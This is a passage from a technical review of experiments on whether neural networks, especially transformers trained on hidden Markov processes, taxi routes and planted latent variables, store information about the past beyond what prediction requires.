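where $X_j$ is one of the $N$ input features, $X_{\setminus j}$ is all the others, and $Q$ is the output, reweighted to emphasise correct predictions. This quantity is small when the output depends on combinations of features that reveal little separately.

Westphal and colleagues argue that such dependence helps networks generalise. But the formula does not contain the hidden layer $T$. Suppose a network reads two random bits and correctly outputs whether they differ. Neither bit alone gives any information about the answer, so the quantity is zero. The hidden layer may still hold both bits, one more than the answer requires. A fall in this measure shows that the output has come to depend on features jointly, but this can happen without the network discarding any surplus information.

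### Recovering a layer's input from its output

Mutual information is hard to estimate in wide layers, so some researchers train a decoder to reconstruct a layer's input. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) applied this method to nine image classifiers in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*. Each convolutional layer processes small patches of the previous layer's output, and the researchers fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct a patch from the layer's response. They scored the decoder by $R^2$, the fraction of the patch's variance that it recovered.

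Among layers that read patches larger than a single position, the first had an $R^2$ of about 1.0 in seven of the nine networks, while the last had 0.1 to 0.4. To separate the effect of training from the effect of architecture, Spiridonov and colleagues repeated the test with random weights in the layer and the same input patches. Across 13 trained models, including four trained on smaller images, the average difference in $R^2$ (trained minus random) ranged from −0.103 to +0.039. Trained weights preserved less in ten models, but often only slightly less. In ResNet50, the difference was −0.003, which is too small to distinguish from the effect of choosing another decoder.

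How much a layer compressed its input was a better guide to recoverability. Compression was measured as the number of directions needed to explain 98% of the variation in the patches, divided by the number of output channels. Layers with a ratio below 1 had an $R^2$ near 1 at any depth, and recoverability fell as the ratio rose. Much of the loss within a layer therefore comes from its width and the variety of its input, more than from its trained weights.

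However, the test examines one layer at a time, so it can miss information that earlier layers discarded. In the last layer of the VGG16 network, recoverability was 0.98 after training on 10 classes and 0.75 after training on 100. Layers with random weights showed almost the same average gap between the two tasks, so the difference came from the patches entering the layers. This may be because earlier layers had simplified their activations more for the 10-class task. The scores also depend on how easily a particular decoder can recover the input. In narrow layers, larger decoders recovered more, so the scores from linear decoders underestimate how much information is present.

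### The functional information bottleneck

Most of these studies measure how much a representation retains about its input. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, also compare what is retained with the exact information the task requires. They trained networks to estimate a hidden quantity from noisy observations, in tasks simple enough that they could calculate the *posterior*, the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to the quantity's possible values. In a sequence task, the posterior is a belief state.

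In earlier work, Orhan and Ma trained a network to combine two noisy cues, froze its hidden layer and connected it to a larger network that also received a third cue. The larger network combined all three cues optimally, which seemed to show that the hidden layer represented the posterior. Kalburge and Lengyel point out that a hidden layer that only copied the two cues would produce the same result, because a capable decoder can compute the posterior from the raw input.

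The *functional information bottleneck* uses two probes of the hidden layer, one to test whether the posterior can be recovered and the other to test whether the original input can be. If the code is minimal, the first probe should succeed, and the second should recover only what the posterior itself reveals about the input. The comparison networks are a "copycat" network, which stores its input, and a network that stores only the posterior.

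In two tasks without a time dimension, the networks received 100 noisy inputs and had 200 hidden neurons. One task was to estimate a quantity from two cues, and the other was to estimate the sum of two quantities. The first probe could recover the posterior reasonably well from the trained networks, but they mostly kept as much information about the input as the copycat did, so they had reformatted their input without compressing it. The training loss was squared error, which rewards only the best single estimate, so the task didn't require representing the whole posterior. This lowers the minimum information needed and puts the networks even further above it. Because they had more hidden neurons than inputs, there was also little pressure to compress.

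The third task strained the network's memory more: a recurrent network with 13 hidden units had to track a changing quantity from 40 noisy measurements, read one at a time. The ideal solution, a *Kalman filter*, updates a running estimate and its uncertainty instead of storing old measurements. The trained network tracked the quantity accurately and lost some information about older measurements, but it kept more than the network that stored only the posterior. During training, the probes became better at recovering the input and worse at recovering the posterior, the reverse of a compression phase. Reducing the network to five hidden units did not produce a minimal code either.

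Some of the input that the recurrent network kept may not be surplus. The probe recovered the posterior less well from this network than from either comparison network, so its state may not have been sufficient. Some of the old measurements it retained may have substituted for the record of uncertainty that a Kalman filter keeps.

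## Experiments on synthetic processes whose belief states are known

Kalburge and Lengyel could compare a network with an ideal observer because they had designed the network's task. Researchers can make the same comparison for next-token prediction by training a transformer on the output of a hidden Markov model. Because they know the hidden Markov model, they can calculate the belief state after any sequence of tokens and look for it in the transformer's activations.

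### Mess3 and the fractal in the residual stream

Shai and colleagues began with Mess3, a machine with three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two, with probability 0.05 each. It then emits the token assigned to its current state with probability 0.85, or one of the other two tokens, with probability 0.075 each.

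Before seeing any tokens, an observer gives each of the three states a probability of 1/3. After an A, her belief is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A changes it to (0.975, 0.013, 0.013), while a B changes it to (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). Each belief is a point in a triangle. Each new token maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy near one corner, and repeating these maps produces a fractal.

The network had four layers, a residual stream of 64 numbers and room for ten tokens. Shai and colleagues trained it for a million steps without weight decay, so one of the few pressures that might have removed surplus information was absent. They then ran it on all possible inputs, recorded the final-layer vector $a$ at every position, and fitted a linear map to the true belief $b$:

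$$b \approx Wa + c.$$

When they plotted the output of this map, the activations reproduced the fractal in detail.

Several controls make it unlikely that the regression created the pattern. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. When Shai and colleagues kept the fractal but shuffled which belief went with which input, the regression mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and the regression's error fell along with the network's loss.

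So the belief is present and easy to read out. In Mess3, though, a network that predicts well could hardly lack it. The probability that the next token is $k$ works out as

$$P(\text{next}=k)=0.114+0.659\,b_k,$$

where $b_k$ is the probability of the state that belongs to $k$. The next-token probabilities are the belief itself, shrunk and shifted. The final layer has to supply those probabilities, so anyone who knows the network's output can calculate the belief. A linear probe could still have failed, because the final vector determines the logarithms of the probabilities linearly, not the probabilities themselves.

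Mess3 is also poorly suited to testing for surplus, because with these settings no two different sequences lead to exactly the same belief. When a belief is written as a ratio of whole numbers in lowest terms, the entry for the latest token is always a multiple of 17, and the other two never are. For example, the belief is 34 : 3 : 3 after an A, and 1854 : 3094 : 273 after an A and then a B. One can therefore identify the latest token from the belief, undo that update, identify the token before it, and continue back to the start.

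Every past therefore has a different future distribution, so no two pasts share a causal state. The surplus $H[R\mid S]$ is then zero for any representation $R$ the network could compute from its input, and even a verbatim copy of all ten tokens would count as minimal.

Only a graded test makes sense here, because the beliefs after ten As and after a B followed by nine As differ by only a few billionths. An almost-minimal network would give these sequences nearly identical vectors, while a network that kept them well apart would be storing a distinction with almost no predictive value. The regression can't distinguish the two networks, because it succeeds if some combination of the 64 numbers matches the belief, regardless of what other combinations contain.

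### RRXOR and the distinctions missing from the last layer

The Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR) process does have equivalent pasts. In this process, two random bits determine every third bit, and the observer doesn't know where in the three-bit cycle the sequence begins. The observer can hold only 36 different beliefs about which of the five hidden states the process is in, but 1,046 different sequences of one to ten bits can occur, so on average about 29 sequences lead to each belief.

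Shai and colleagues couldn't recover these beliefs from any single layer, including the final one, but they could when they concatenated the vectors from all the layers. Many of the 36 beliefs share their next-token predictions with other beliefs, so they checked whether the regression had merely found those predictions. For every pair of beliefs, they compared the distance between the two representations with the distance between the true beliefs, which gave an $R^2$ of 0.95, and with the distance between the next-token predictions, which gave an $R^2$ of only 0.31.

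The 0.95 is partly due to the test itself, because the regression was fitted to reproduce the true beliefs. The comparison shows that the fit succeeded and that next-token predictions alone could not have produced the result. The network holds information about later tokens that its training never scored directly at that position.

Some of the fit could be due to chance. Four layers of 64 numbers give a vector with 256 entries, and even if those entries were random, a linear map from them to 1,046 unrelated targets would account for about a quarter of the variance. Shai and colleagues describe held-out and shuffled controls for Mess3, and the same controls would matter more for RRXOR.

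Their theory predicts the failure at the final layer. Once an observer knows her place in the cycle, her causal state has an entropy of 2.25 bits. Three of the five causal states give even odds for the next bit, and merging them reduces the entropy to 1.25 bits. The final layer could therefore lose one bit on average without affecting its prediction of the next bit.

The failure is some evidence against the idea that transformers carry everything forward in readable form. But the final layer may still hold the information in a nonlinear form. No single earlier layer held the full belief in linear form either, so the network may never have assembled it in one place.

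Neither result tests whether the network also distinguishes between sequences that lead to the same belief. If its representation were minimal, the 1,046 sequences would produce only 36 different combinations of activations. The experiment in *toy transformers may represent belief state geometry* tests for such distinctions directly, using a coin that becomes irrelevant to prediction.

Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the network uses the beliefs they read out. The network learned to represent these beliefs linearly, but it could have solved RRXOR without doing so. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand, which predicts the process perfectly but has no linear map from activations to beliefs.

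*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) returns to the Mess3 network to test whether it uses the belief that a probe reads from its activations. Mess3 suits this test because the correct output is known for every belief. An experimenter can edit the activations so that the probe reads a different belief, then check whether the network's predictions change as they should. The paper's finding, given in its subtitle, is that "unregularized probes favor intervention-unfaithful features". A probe fitted without a penalty on large weights can thus achieve near-perfect accuracy by reading directions that don't reliably change the network's predictions as they should when edited. This could happen if the activations represent the belief in several ways and the later computation uses only some of them.

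### How attention builds an approximate belief

Bayes' rule updates a belief one token at a time, but attention combines all the earlier tokens in a single weighted sum. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues worked out how a transformer updates beliefs under this constraint in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025). They trained one-layer transformers on versions of Mess3 with different settings and found that the residual stream between the attention step and the MLP contained a different fractal from the one that the true beliefs form.

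Attention can add up contributions from separate tokens, but a single layer of it can't easily adjust each contribution in light of the others. Piotrowski and colleagues therefore wrote down the best guess that treats each token on its own:

$$r_d=\pi+\sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[P(S_d\mid X_s=x_s)-\pi\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the belief before any tokens arrive, and $S_d$ is the hidden state at the current position $d$. Each bracket is the correction the observer would make if $x_s$ were the only token she had seen. They call this a *constrained belief update*.

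In Mess3, a token's correction to the state probabilities is multiplied by $1-3x$ for each step into the past, where $x$ is the probability of moving to a particular other state. If $x=0.15$ and each state emits its own token with probability 0.6, the latest A adds 0.267 to the probability of its state, an A one step back adds 0.147, and an A two steps back adds 0.081. After four As, adding the corrections to the initial probability of 1/3 gives 0.872, whereas Bayes' rule gives 0.808. The sum is too high because each correction is calculated as if its token were the first.

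The trained networks matched this account closely. Their attention weights decayed with distance at the predicted rate and hardly depended on which tokens were present. The contributions attention copied from each position pointed towards the three corners of a triangle, one for each token. The MLP then transformed the resulting pattern into the true belief geometry. The agreement was best when a state emitted its own token with probability 0.2 to 0.6. The formula breaks down quickly with the more informative tokens in the original experiment, where it would give a "probability" of 1.29 after two As in a row.

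The theory also predicted that networks with one attention head would fail to learn the right geometry when $x$ is greater than 1/3. The factor $1-3x$ is then negative, so successive corrections must alternate in sign, but attention weights cannot be negative. In the experiments, networks with one head learned a distorted geometry and predicted worse, while networks with two heads used them to make positive and negative contributions and recovered the right geometry.

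This explains where the belief comes from in Mess3. It also suggests that the result of the attention step may remain in the final vectors if the MLP doesn't cancel it. A Mess3 belief needs only two dimensions. For the setting with $x=0.15$ and 0.6, Piotrowski and colleagues report that the first two principal directions accounted for 77% of the variance in the final vectors, and a third brought the total to 98%. For $x=0.5$ and 0.6, the first two accounted for 71%, and seven were needed to reach 97%.

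The additional directions could hold remnants of the attention step or the token's position. They could also come from a curved encoding of the belief, which would span more than two dimensions without storing any other information. Piotrowski and colleagues don't explain the higher dimensionality at $x=0.5$, so it is at most a hint that the model stores more than prediction needs.

Their account does not carry over directly to RRXOR, where earlier bits are informative about the present hidden state only in combination. Every correction in the sum is therefore zero except the one from the current token. A transformer has to combine bits before it can form a useful belief, which may be why the RRXOR beliefs were spread over several layers.

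### Five processes at once

Suppose a sequence combines the outputs of two independent machines, each with two hidden states. An observer's belief about their joint state has four entries. If the observer gives probability $p$ to the first state of one machine and $q$ to the first state of the other, the entries are $pq$, $p(1-q)$, $(1-p)q$ and $(1-p)(1-q)$. A network could represent these products, which vary in three dimensions, or only $p$ and $q$, which need two. The difference grows quickly as the number of machines increases.

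Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested which option transformers learn. They ran three copies of Mess3 and two copies of the Bloch Walk in parallel. No finite hidden Markov model can generate the Bloch Walk, but its equivalent of a belief is a point in a disc. At each step, the five outputs together determined a single token from a vocabulary of 432. The network received only the token's number, with no indication that it combined five parts.

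The joint belief varies in 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs about the five processes need only ten. In a network whose residual stream had 120 numbers per position, about 100 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations before training. During training, this number dropped below ten and then settled at 11, whereas a joint representation would have needed about 135. The result was much the same in a network with 480 numbers per position, which had ample room for the joint representation. The beliefs about each process also occupied nearly perpendicular parts of the residual stream.

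The paper proves that converting a joint belief into separate beliefs loses no information when the processes are independent, so the network can go from 100 dimensions to 11 without discarding anything. One can recover the joint belief from its five parts, just as one can calculate the four products from $p$ and $q$. Neither format contains more information than prediction needs. The experiment shows that networks tend to use the compact format, but this is little evidence about whether they also store things that prediction doesn't need.

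The 95% threshold can miss a lot of information about the past that prediction doesn't need. Fifty unrelated yes-or-no facts about the past, each accounting for 0.1% of the variance, would fit into the remaining 5%. A network with 120 numbers per position has enough spare dimensions to store each fact in its own, and without noise a linear probe could read them all. The measure also depends only on shares of the variance, so if training makes the useful directions grow, the others account for a smaller share even if they haven't shrunk.

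The Bloch Walk makes a sharper test possible, because its outputs can cancel. With the settings used for the independent processes, the matrices that update the belief after outputs 0 and 1 satisfy

$$T^{(0)}T^{(1)}=T^{(1)}T^{(0)}=0.04\,I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Rescaling removes the factor of 0.04, so a 0 followed by a 1 returns the belief exactly to its starting point. So does a 1 followed by a 0. If the other four processes have the same history, these two pasts are equivalent, and a minimal representation would not reveal which had occurred.

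Some measurements hint that the network does keep this distinction. Its token embeddings, the vectors that start the residual stream, had about 12 significant dimensions, the number needed to identify the latest output of every process. Each Mess3 copy takes two and each Bloch Walk takes three. When Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues varied the history of one Bloch Walk and held everything else fixed, four dimensions were needed to capture 95% of the variance in the final activations, although the belief needs only two. Perhaps the final activations still identify the latest output, even when the belief does not depend on it. Comparing sequences in which a Bloch Walk emits 0 and then 1 with sequences in which it emits 1 and then 0 would settle this, but the paper doesn't make that comparison.

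The same researchers also studied a chain of processes in which each depended on the outputs of those before it. The network again needed about ten dimensions. The theory predicts this because an observer who sees the tokens can still track the five beliefs separately.

In another experiment, they gave each token a probability $\varepsilon$ of being replaced by a random one. This makes the beliefs about the five processes depend on each other. If a token would be surprising for one process, the observer has reason to suspect that the whole token is noise, and so to discount what it suggests about the other four. A network that stores only five separate beliefs loses these dependencies and predicts less well than it could.

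At every noise level, the networks' representations still shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred steps. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.05 or below, they stayed close to that format. With more noise, they gradually spread into more dimensions as training continued and the loss fell. The researchers conclude that transformers are biased towards representing beliefs separately, even when doing so makes their predictions less accurate.

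This is a preference for simplicity but not for minimal representations, because the early representation in these runs appears to lack information that the network needs. A network can omit useful connections between the processes while retaining useless details about their past outputs.

Recurrent networks showed the same tendency, but more weakly. A simple recurrent network with a 32-number state needed about ten dimensions to capture 95% of the variance, and one with a 64-number state needed about 16. One might have expected recurrent networks to use fewer dimensions, because they have to carry everything in their state.

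### What happens with much longer training

A network might still be converging on the ideal belief when an experiment stops. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 transformers on the original Mess3 process for 10 million steps, ten times as long as Shai and colleagues had. Their excess loss over an ideal observer kept falling roughly as a power of the number of steps, as did the error of a linear probe for the belief, and the fractal became sharper throughout.

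Farrugia-Roberts trained one more network for 100 million steps. Its probe error kept falling for roughly the first 30 million steps, then rose and seemed to be levelling off by the end. Too little data can't explain the rise, because only 59,049 sequences of ten tokens are possible and the network saw 640 million samples in its first 10 million steps.

One possible explanation is that the network was approaching a destination close to the ideal belief but not identical to it. Let $\gamma(n)$ be its activations after $n$ steps, $\alpha$ the point they are approaching, and $\beta=\alpha+\delta$ the ideal. The squared distance from the ideal is then

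$$\|\beta-\gamma(n)\|^2=\|\alpha-\gamma(n)\|^2-2\,(\gamma(n)-\alpha)\cdot\delta+\|\delta\|^2.$$

Early in training the first term dominates, and the error falls steadily. At the end only $\|\delta\|^2$ remains, and the error plateaus at that value. In between, the network may pass closer to the ideal than its final position, in which case the error dips below the plateau and then rises to it. Farrugia-Roberts devised this model after seeing the error rise and used it to predict the plateau before it appeared. But a simple version of the model did not fit the measured curve, and the late rise has so far been observed in only one network.

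A transformer of finite size can't compute the exact Bayesian belief for this process, so the best representation it can achieve may differ slightly from that belief. This weakens the case that training ends at the causal states, at least in their exact form.

The probe error doesn't show whether the network stores surplus information, though. If the network added a record of its first token in a new direction, the probe could ignore that direction and the probe error would stay the same. The error would also rise without any surplus if the network started to encode the belief along a curve. As Farrugia-Roberts points out, the link between probe error and loss is only a correlation, so it doesn't show that sharper beliefs caused the better predictions.

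### A hidden variable planted in ordinary text

All these processes are far simpler than language. For real text, nobody can write down the hidden states or calculate an ideal observer's beliefs. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, made both possible for one hidden variable by adding it to the text.

The text came from the language model Gemma-2-2B. Jerpelea chose eight unrelated directions from a sparse autoencoder and added one of them to the model's residual stream as it generated each token, which slightly changed the model's word probabilities. The active direction was the hidden variable. It stayed the same from one token to the next with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring of eight. The resulting 400,000 documents looked like ordinary, if somewhat incoherent, prose.

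Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on this text alone. An ideal observer for the planted variable knows the ring and the probabilities Gemma would give each token under each of the eight directions. Jerpelea could calculate this observer's belief exactly, because the steering affected only the token being written and did not change the stored context. Even this observer identified the active direction only 76.2% of the time.

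A linear probe on the new model's best layer recovered the observer's belief with an $R^2$ of 0.49 and identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A model trained on text without any steering did much worse at matching the belief. It still identified the direction more often than chance, probably because the eight directions correspond to features of ordinary text.

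In a second, more demanding control, Jerpelea trained another model on text with the same eight directions, but let the variable jump to any of the other seven instead of only to its neighbours. On the original documents, this model reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 and an accuracy of 52%. Most of the first model's success therefore came from recognising the current direction from recent words, which requires no knowledge of the ring. The remaining 0.08 of $R^2$ seems to reflect what the first model had learned about how the variable moves. The two models performed equally well before the variable's first move in a document, when knowledge of the ring doesn't help.

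The model's representations of the eight directions also formed a ring. Jerpelea first averaged the activations for each direction and found the averages in the correct circular order, but noticed that this could be an artefact. Just after a move, the activations may still reflect the previous direction, which is always a neighbour, and this alone would pull neighbouring averages together. Jerpelea removed this problem by using only tokens from before the first move. The ring then no longer appeared in the plane of greatest variation, but it was still present in another plane. The true order fitted best of the 2,520 possible circular orders, whereas its fit was unremarkable in both control models.

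This is the best evidence here that belief tracking isn't limited to toy languages, although it comes from a single arrangement of one planted variable, and Jerpelea did not test whether the model uses the information the probe decodes. The experiment can't show whether the model stores more about the past than prediction needs, because the ideal belief covers only the planted variable. The model also has to predict the words, which requires grammar, topic and much else from the text. Without knowing the causal states of the text as a whole, no one can tell which of the other information in the model's activations is unnecessary.

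## Direct tests for information that prediction no longer needs

To test for surplus without working out every causal state, an experimenter can design a process in which a variable helps prediction for a while and then provably stops helping. Suppose each sequence opens with a coin toss, written as the token H or T. The next ten tokens are each *a* or *b*, and the probability of *a* is 0.9 after heads and 0.1 after tails. After those ten tokens, *a* and *b* are equally likely regardless of the toss. Pasts that differ only in the toss then have the same distribution over futures, so a network that still stores the toss holds one bit of surplus.

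### Designing the test

The experimenter first fits a probe for the coin's outcome at, say, the thirtieth token. If the probe works, the surplus is present and easy to read out. She then removes the outcome from the activations at that token and measures the loss. An unchanged loss suggests that the network wasn't using the outcome, but the loss would also stay the same if the removal had failed. So she repeats the removal right after the toss, where a successful removal should raise the loss on the next token from 0.47 bits to 1 bit.

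Detecting surplus information requires a direct probe because a representation can predict well however much surplus it stores. *Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model* (2026) illustrates this with a process whose minimal representation has four states. If adding a representation's previous value improves the predictions, the representation is not sufficient. This check detected a representation that stored too little, but both the four-state representation and a redundant eight-state one passed.

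The coin must also be useless for predicting any future output, which is easy to get wrong. *Recursive Memory for Prediction and Generation* (Feng and Meng, 2026) considers a recurrent model that reports how many of the last $n$ bits were 1s. If $n$ is 100, seven bits are enough to store the answer. But at the next step the oldest bit leaves the window, and the model can update an exact count only if it knows what that bit was, so it has to store all 100 bits. A researcher who looked only at the current answer would wrongly classify most of that memory as surplus.

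In *What Can a Recurrent State Safely Forget?*, Zhang and Xu (2026) define a *predictive fibre* as a set of hidden states that give the same predictions for every possible future. A change to the hidden state is harmless exactly when the new state is in the same fibre as the old one. If the state has $d$ dimensions and the predictions depend on $k$ of them, one can remove at most $d-k$ independent directions without changing any prediction. Zhang and Xu also distinguish the small set of futures used to check a removal from a wider set used to audit that check, because two states can give the same predictions on the small set but different ones on the wider set. For the coin, this means measuring the loss over long continuations as well as on the next token.

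A probe may also succeed on an untrained network, since attention with random weights still mixes earlier tokens into later positions. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained transformers on variants of the board game Othello and probed for the colour of the piece on each square. In one variant, pieces never flip and each square always receives the same colour. Colour in this variant isn't strictly surplus information, because the occupied squares determine it. The probes read the colours perfectly from both the trained network and an untrained one. When the researchers edited the colours in the trained network's activations, its predicted moves did not change to match the edited board.

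### The obsolete coin

*toy transformers may represent belief state geometry*, an informal study posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, describes a test of this kind on small transformers. It extends the work of Shai and colleagues by adding a coin whose outcome affects the hidden state for part of the sequence and then becomes irrelevant. The outcome stayed readable in the residual stream long after that point, although the experimenter had expected the network to discard it.

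To remove the coin, the experimenter used the difference between the average activations after heads and after tails,

$$d=\mathbb{E}[h\mid\text{heads}]-\mathbb{E}[h\mid\text{tails}],$$

and deleted each activation's component along $d$. Doing this after the coin had become useless left the network's predictions as accurate as before. Doing it while the coin still mattered made the loss spike.

Jiang's objection to deleting a single direction applies less here, because he deleted the direction that a probe had found, while this test deletes the direction of the difference between the average heads and tails activations. This deletion makes the two averages equal, so no newly fitted linear probe can achieve a lower cross-entropy than one that ignores the activations. The loss is convex, so replacing each activation with the average for its outcome can't raise a linear probe's loss, and those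 averages are now the same. In Jiang's example of a value stored twice, $h=(y,y)$, the difference in averages points along $(1,1)$, and deleting that direction removes both copies.

This guarantee covers only linear probes, and only the vectors in which the experimenter deleted the coin. Later layers might recover it from earlier positions. The spike in the loss counts against this, because if the network could easily recover the coin, deleting it should not have raised the loss much. The claim that the coin is surplus doesn't depend on the ablation, because the design of the process guarantees that the coin is useless and the probe shows that it is there. The ablation shows that the network has also stopped using it.

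The experimenter then tried to make the network discard the coin by narrowing the residual stream, but the network kept it. The post attributes this to attention, because the coin is still in the context and the network can derive it again at any time. The next experiment put many coins into each sequence, over six "epochs", apparently the stretches in which different coins matter. Here the narrower networks did lose information, starting with the oldest coins.

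The post concludes that networks under pressure forget by age and not by usefulness alone. This goes a little beyond the evidence, because the coins competing for space were all obsolete. A test that separates age from usefulness would need an old coin that still matters and a recent one that doesn't. The networks could also forget the oldest coins first because of how attention works. In the Mess3 networks that Piotrowski and colleagues studied, attention weights fell with distance, and a similar decline here would weaken the signal from the oldest coins most.

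It is also hard to tell whether the information about the oldest coins had really gone. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) examines small networks after further training had suppressed one feature. Linear probes for the feature fell to near chance, but a probe built from decision trees still scored 0.72, down from 0.93 before the suppression, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding noise equal to 10% of the activations' typical size lowered that score to 0.50. The feature was still present but faint, and a linear probe alone would have made it look deleted.

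The coin study is one informal experiment on toy networks. It has an open-source repository, with code that its author built using Anthropic's Claude, but the text doesn't give probe accuracies, losses or widths. Readers therefore can't judge how readable the coin remained or how small a change in the loss had to be to count as no change. The text also doesn't mention an untrained network as a control. Still, the main result is what one would expect given the residual stream and a loss that doesn't penalise surplus information.

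The post proposes repeating the test on a state-space model, which has to carry the coin forward in its state because it can't look back at the text. An experiment by Brodjian and colleagues suggests that looking back matters. They trained a transformer to predict views of moving discs and made it form an internal state before it received the next camera angle. This made the discs' positions easier to edit in its activations, but the benefit disappeared when the final step could read the whole history. Looking back is unlikely to be the only cause of surplus information, however, because Kalburge and Lengyel's recurrent network couldn't look back and still retained more about old measurements than the ideal solution does.

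### Predictive rate-distortion

When memory is too small for everything that prediction needs, a predictor has to give up some accuracy. *Predictive rate-distortion* theory calculates the best accuracy for a given amount of memory or, equivalently, the least memory for a given accuracy. If $D$ is the largest average error that we will accept, the least memory is

$$M(D)=\min_{\text{error}\,\le\, D} I[\overleftarrow{X};R],$$

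where the minimum runs over all representations $R$ of the past, including noisy ones.

In the weather town, each day repeats the last with probability 0.9, and the forecaster only has to guess wet or dry. She is right 90% of the time with a full bit of memory and 50% of the time with none. A record of today's weather that is wrong one day in four holds only 0.19 bits, but it lets her be right 70% of the time. The first 0.19 bits therefore bring half of the possible improvement, and the other half requires another 0.81 bits.

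The causal states make this calculation much easier. In *Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction* (2014), which the coin study cites as its inspiration, Marzen and Crutchfield show how to calculate the trade-off from causal states instead of from ever longer pasts and futures, whose number soon becomes unmanageable. To see what this implies for surplus, split the memory into two parts:

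$$I[\overleftarrow{X};R]=I[S;R]+I[\overleftarrow{X};R\mid S].$$

Only the information about the causal state $S$ can improve predictions. The last term is surplus, so it is zero for every predictor that achieves the best trade-off, however tight the limit. An ideal predictor short of memory would discard all its obsolete coins before any useful information. The coins are equally useless, so the theory doesn't determine which should go first. Losing the oldest first is compatible with the theory, but keeping any of them while losing useful information is not.

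The theory limits memory in bits, but narrowing a residual stream limits only the number of coordinates, so the coin experiment is at best a loose test of the theory.

### Recurrent networks measured against the bound

Marzen and Crutchfield (2019), in *Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata and Recurrent Networks, Revisited*, compared trained predictors with this bound. They generated 5,000 symbols from each of a set of processes that emit 0s and 1s and have at most four causal states, and trained the predictors on the first half. The predictors were LSTMs (recurrent networks with gates that control what the state keeps), reservoir computers (recurrent networks with fixed random weights and a trained output) and logistic regressions on the last few symbols.

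The LSTMs fell short of the best possible accuracy by 3.9% on average, the reservoirs by 4.0% and the regressions by 6.5%. Even with the best size chosen for each process, the worst shortfalls were 4.6%, 9.7% and 27.3%. Such errors are surprising because the processes are so simple. For the Even Process, a recurrent network with one unit can track the causal state exactly, using the update

$$h_{t+1}=x_t(1-h_t).$$

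The unit is 1 when the process is halfway through a pair of 1s and 0 otherwise. The trained networks had up to 121 units and were still slightly below the optimum. Marzen and Crutchfield point out that methods designed to infer causal states find the right machine almost every time, with far less data.

Many of the networks also had a higher rate than the optimal predictor. Marzen and Crutchfield measured this rate as the entropy of the networks' guesses, not of their internal states, so it isn't direct evidence of surplus information. An LSTM that stored every symbol it had read would have the same rate as one that stored only the causal state, provided they made the same guesses. The comparison therefore tests whether the networks were optimal. The networks were trained on 2,500 symbols per process, so the comparison also provides little evidence about what networks trained on far more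 data would do.

### Whether models treat equivalent pasts alike

Other researchers test whether a model's output differs after equivalent pasts. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a list of turns. Two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination allow the same continuations.

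Their *sequence compression* test takes two such routes of equal length. It samples 30 continuations from the model after one route, using only turns that the model gives a probability above 1%. The model passes only if it also gives every turn in those continuations a probability above 1% after the other route.

| Training routes | Top prediction is a legal turn | Probe finds the intersection | Compression score |
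|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Shortest paths with varied street lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The random-walk model did almost perfectly on a companion test of whether it distinguishes routes to different states, but it didn't always treat routes to the same state as equivalent. When Vafa and colleagues compared only single next turns, the model's compression score was 1.00, so the disagreements appeared only in longer continuations.

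Vafa and colleagues tested compression in Othello, where different openings can lead to the same board. A model trained on synthetic games scored 0.98, and one trained on championship games scored 0.00. The researchers also gave eight language models seating puzzles with three people that described the same situation in different ways. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 for compression, and the other models scored between 0.08 and 0.53.

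These failures differ from the obsolete coin because they change the output. A network that stored its entire route but gave the same forecasts after both routes would pass the test, as would the forecaster with the thirty-year diary, so a high score is not evidence that a representation is minimal. A low score means that the model's forecasts depend on something they shouldn't, which can make the model less reliable in unfamiliar situations. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of the championship model's moves with random legal ones, only 66% of its games remained valid, compared with 99% for the synthetic model.

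The score can make a model look worse than it is. Thirty continuations of 50 turns contain 1,500 turns, so a model would fail more than half the time even if the two forecasts disagreed, independently, about only one turn in 2,000. The test also treats two pasts as equivalent if the same moves are *legal*, whereas causal states require the same probabilities for future moves. Championship players don't choose among legal moves at random, and the way they reached a position may reveal something about how they will continue. A model that used that information could predict well and still fail the test.

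Later work has used the taxi test to compare training methods. Teoh and colleagues measured 0.65 for an ordinary transformer and 0.71 for one that also learned to predict its own next internal state. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) compares hidden states directly. When training required predictions further ahead, the states were more alike for routes that shared a position and goal, but only slightly more alike for routes that differed in either.

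### Surplus that the network uses

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk taxi model's activations to find out why it fails. Of the 146 pairs of routes they examined, 94 failed the compression test. In every pair, the activations at the end of both routes identified the correct shared intersection. The errors came later, when the continuation took the taxi into situations that were rare in training. The signal for its current position then weakened, and interference from the signals for other intersections led to illegal turns.

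To check this, they kept the routes fixed and moved only the destination. The compression score fell from 0.983 for the nearest destinations to 0.167 for the farthest, although the shared intersection could still be identified from the activations in 99.8% of cases. Strengthening the correct position signal throughout the ride raised the model's overall score from 0.524 to 0.691. Much of the model's apparent failure to recognise the same place therefore came from losing track of later places.

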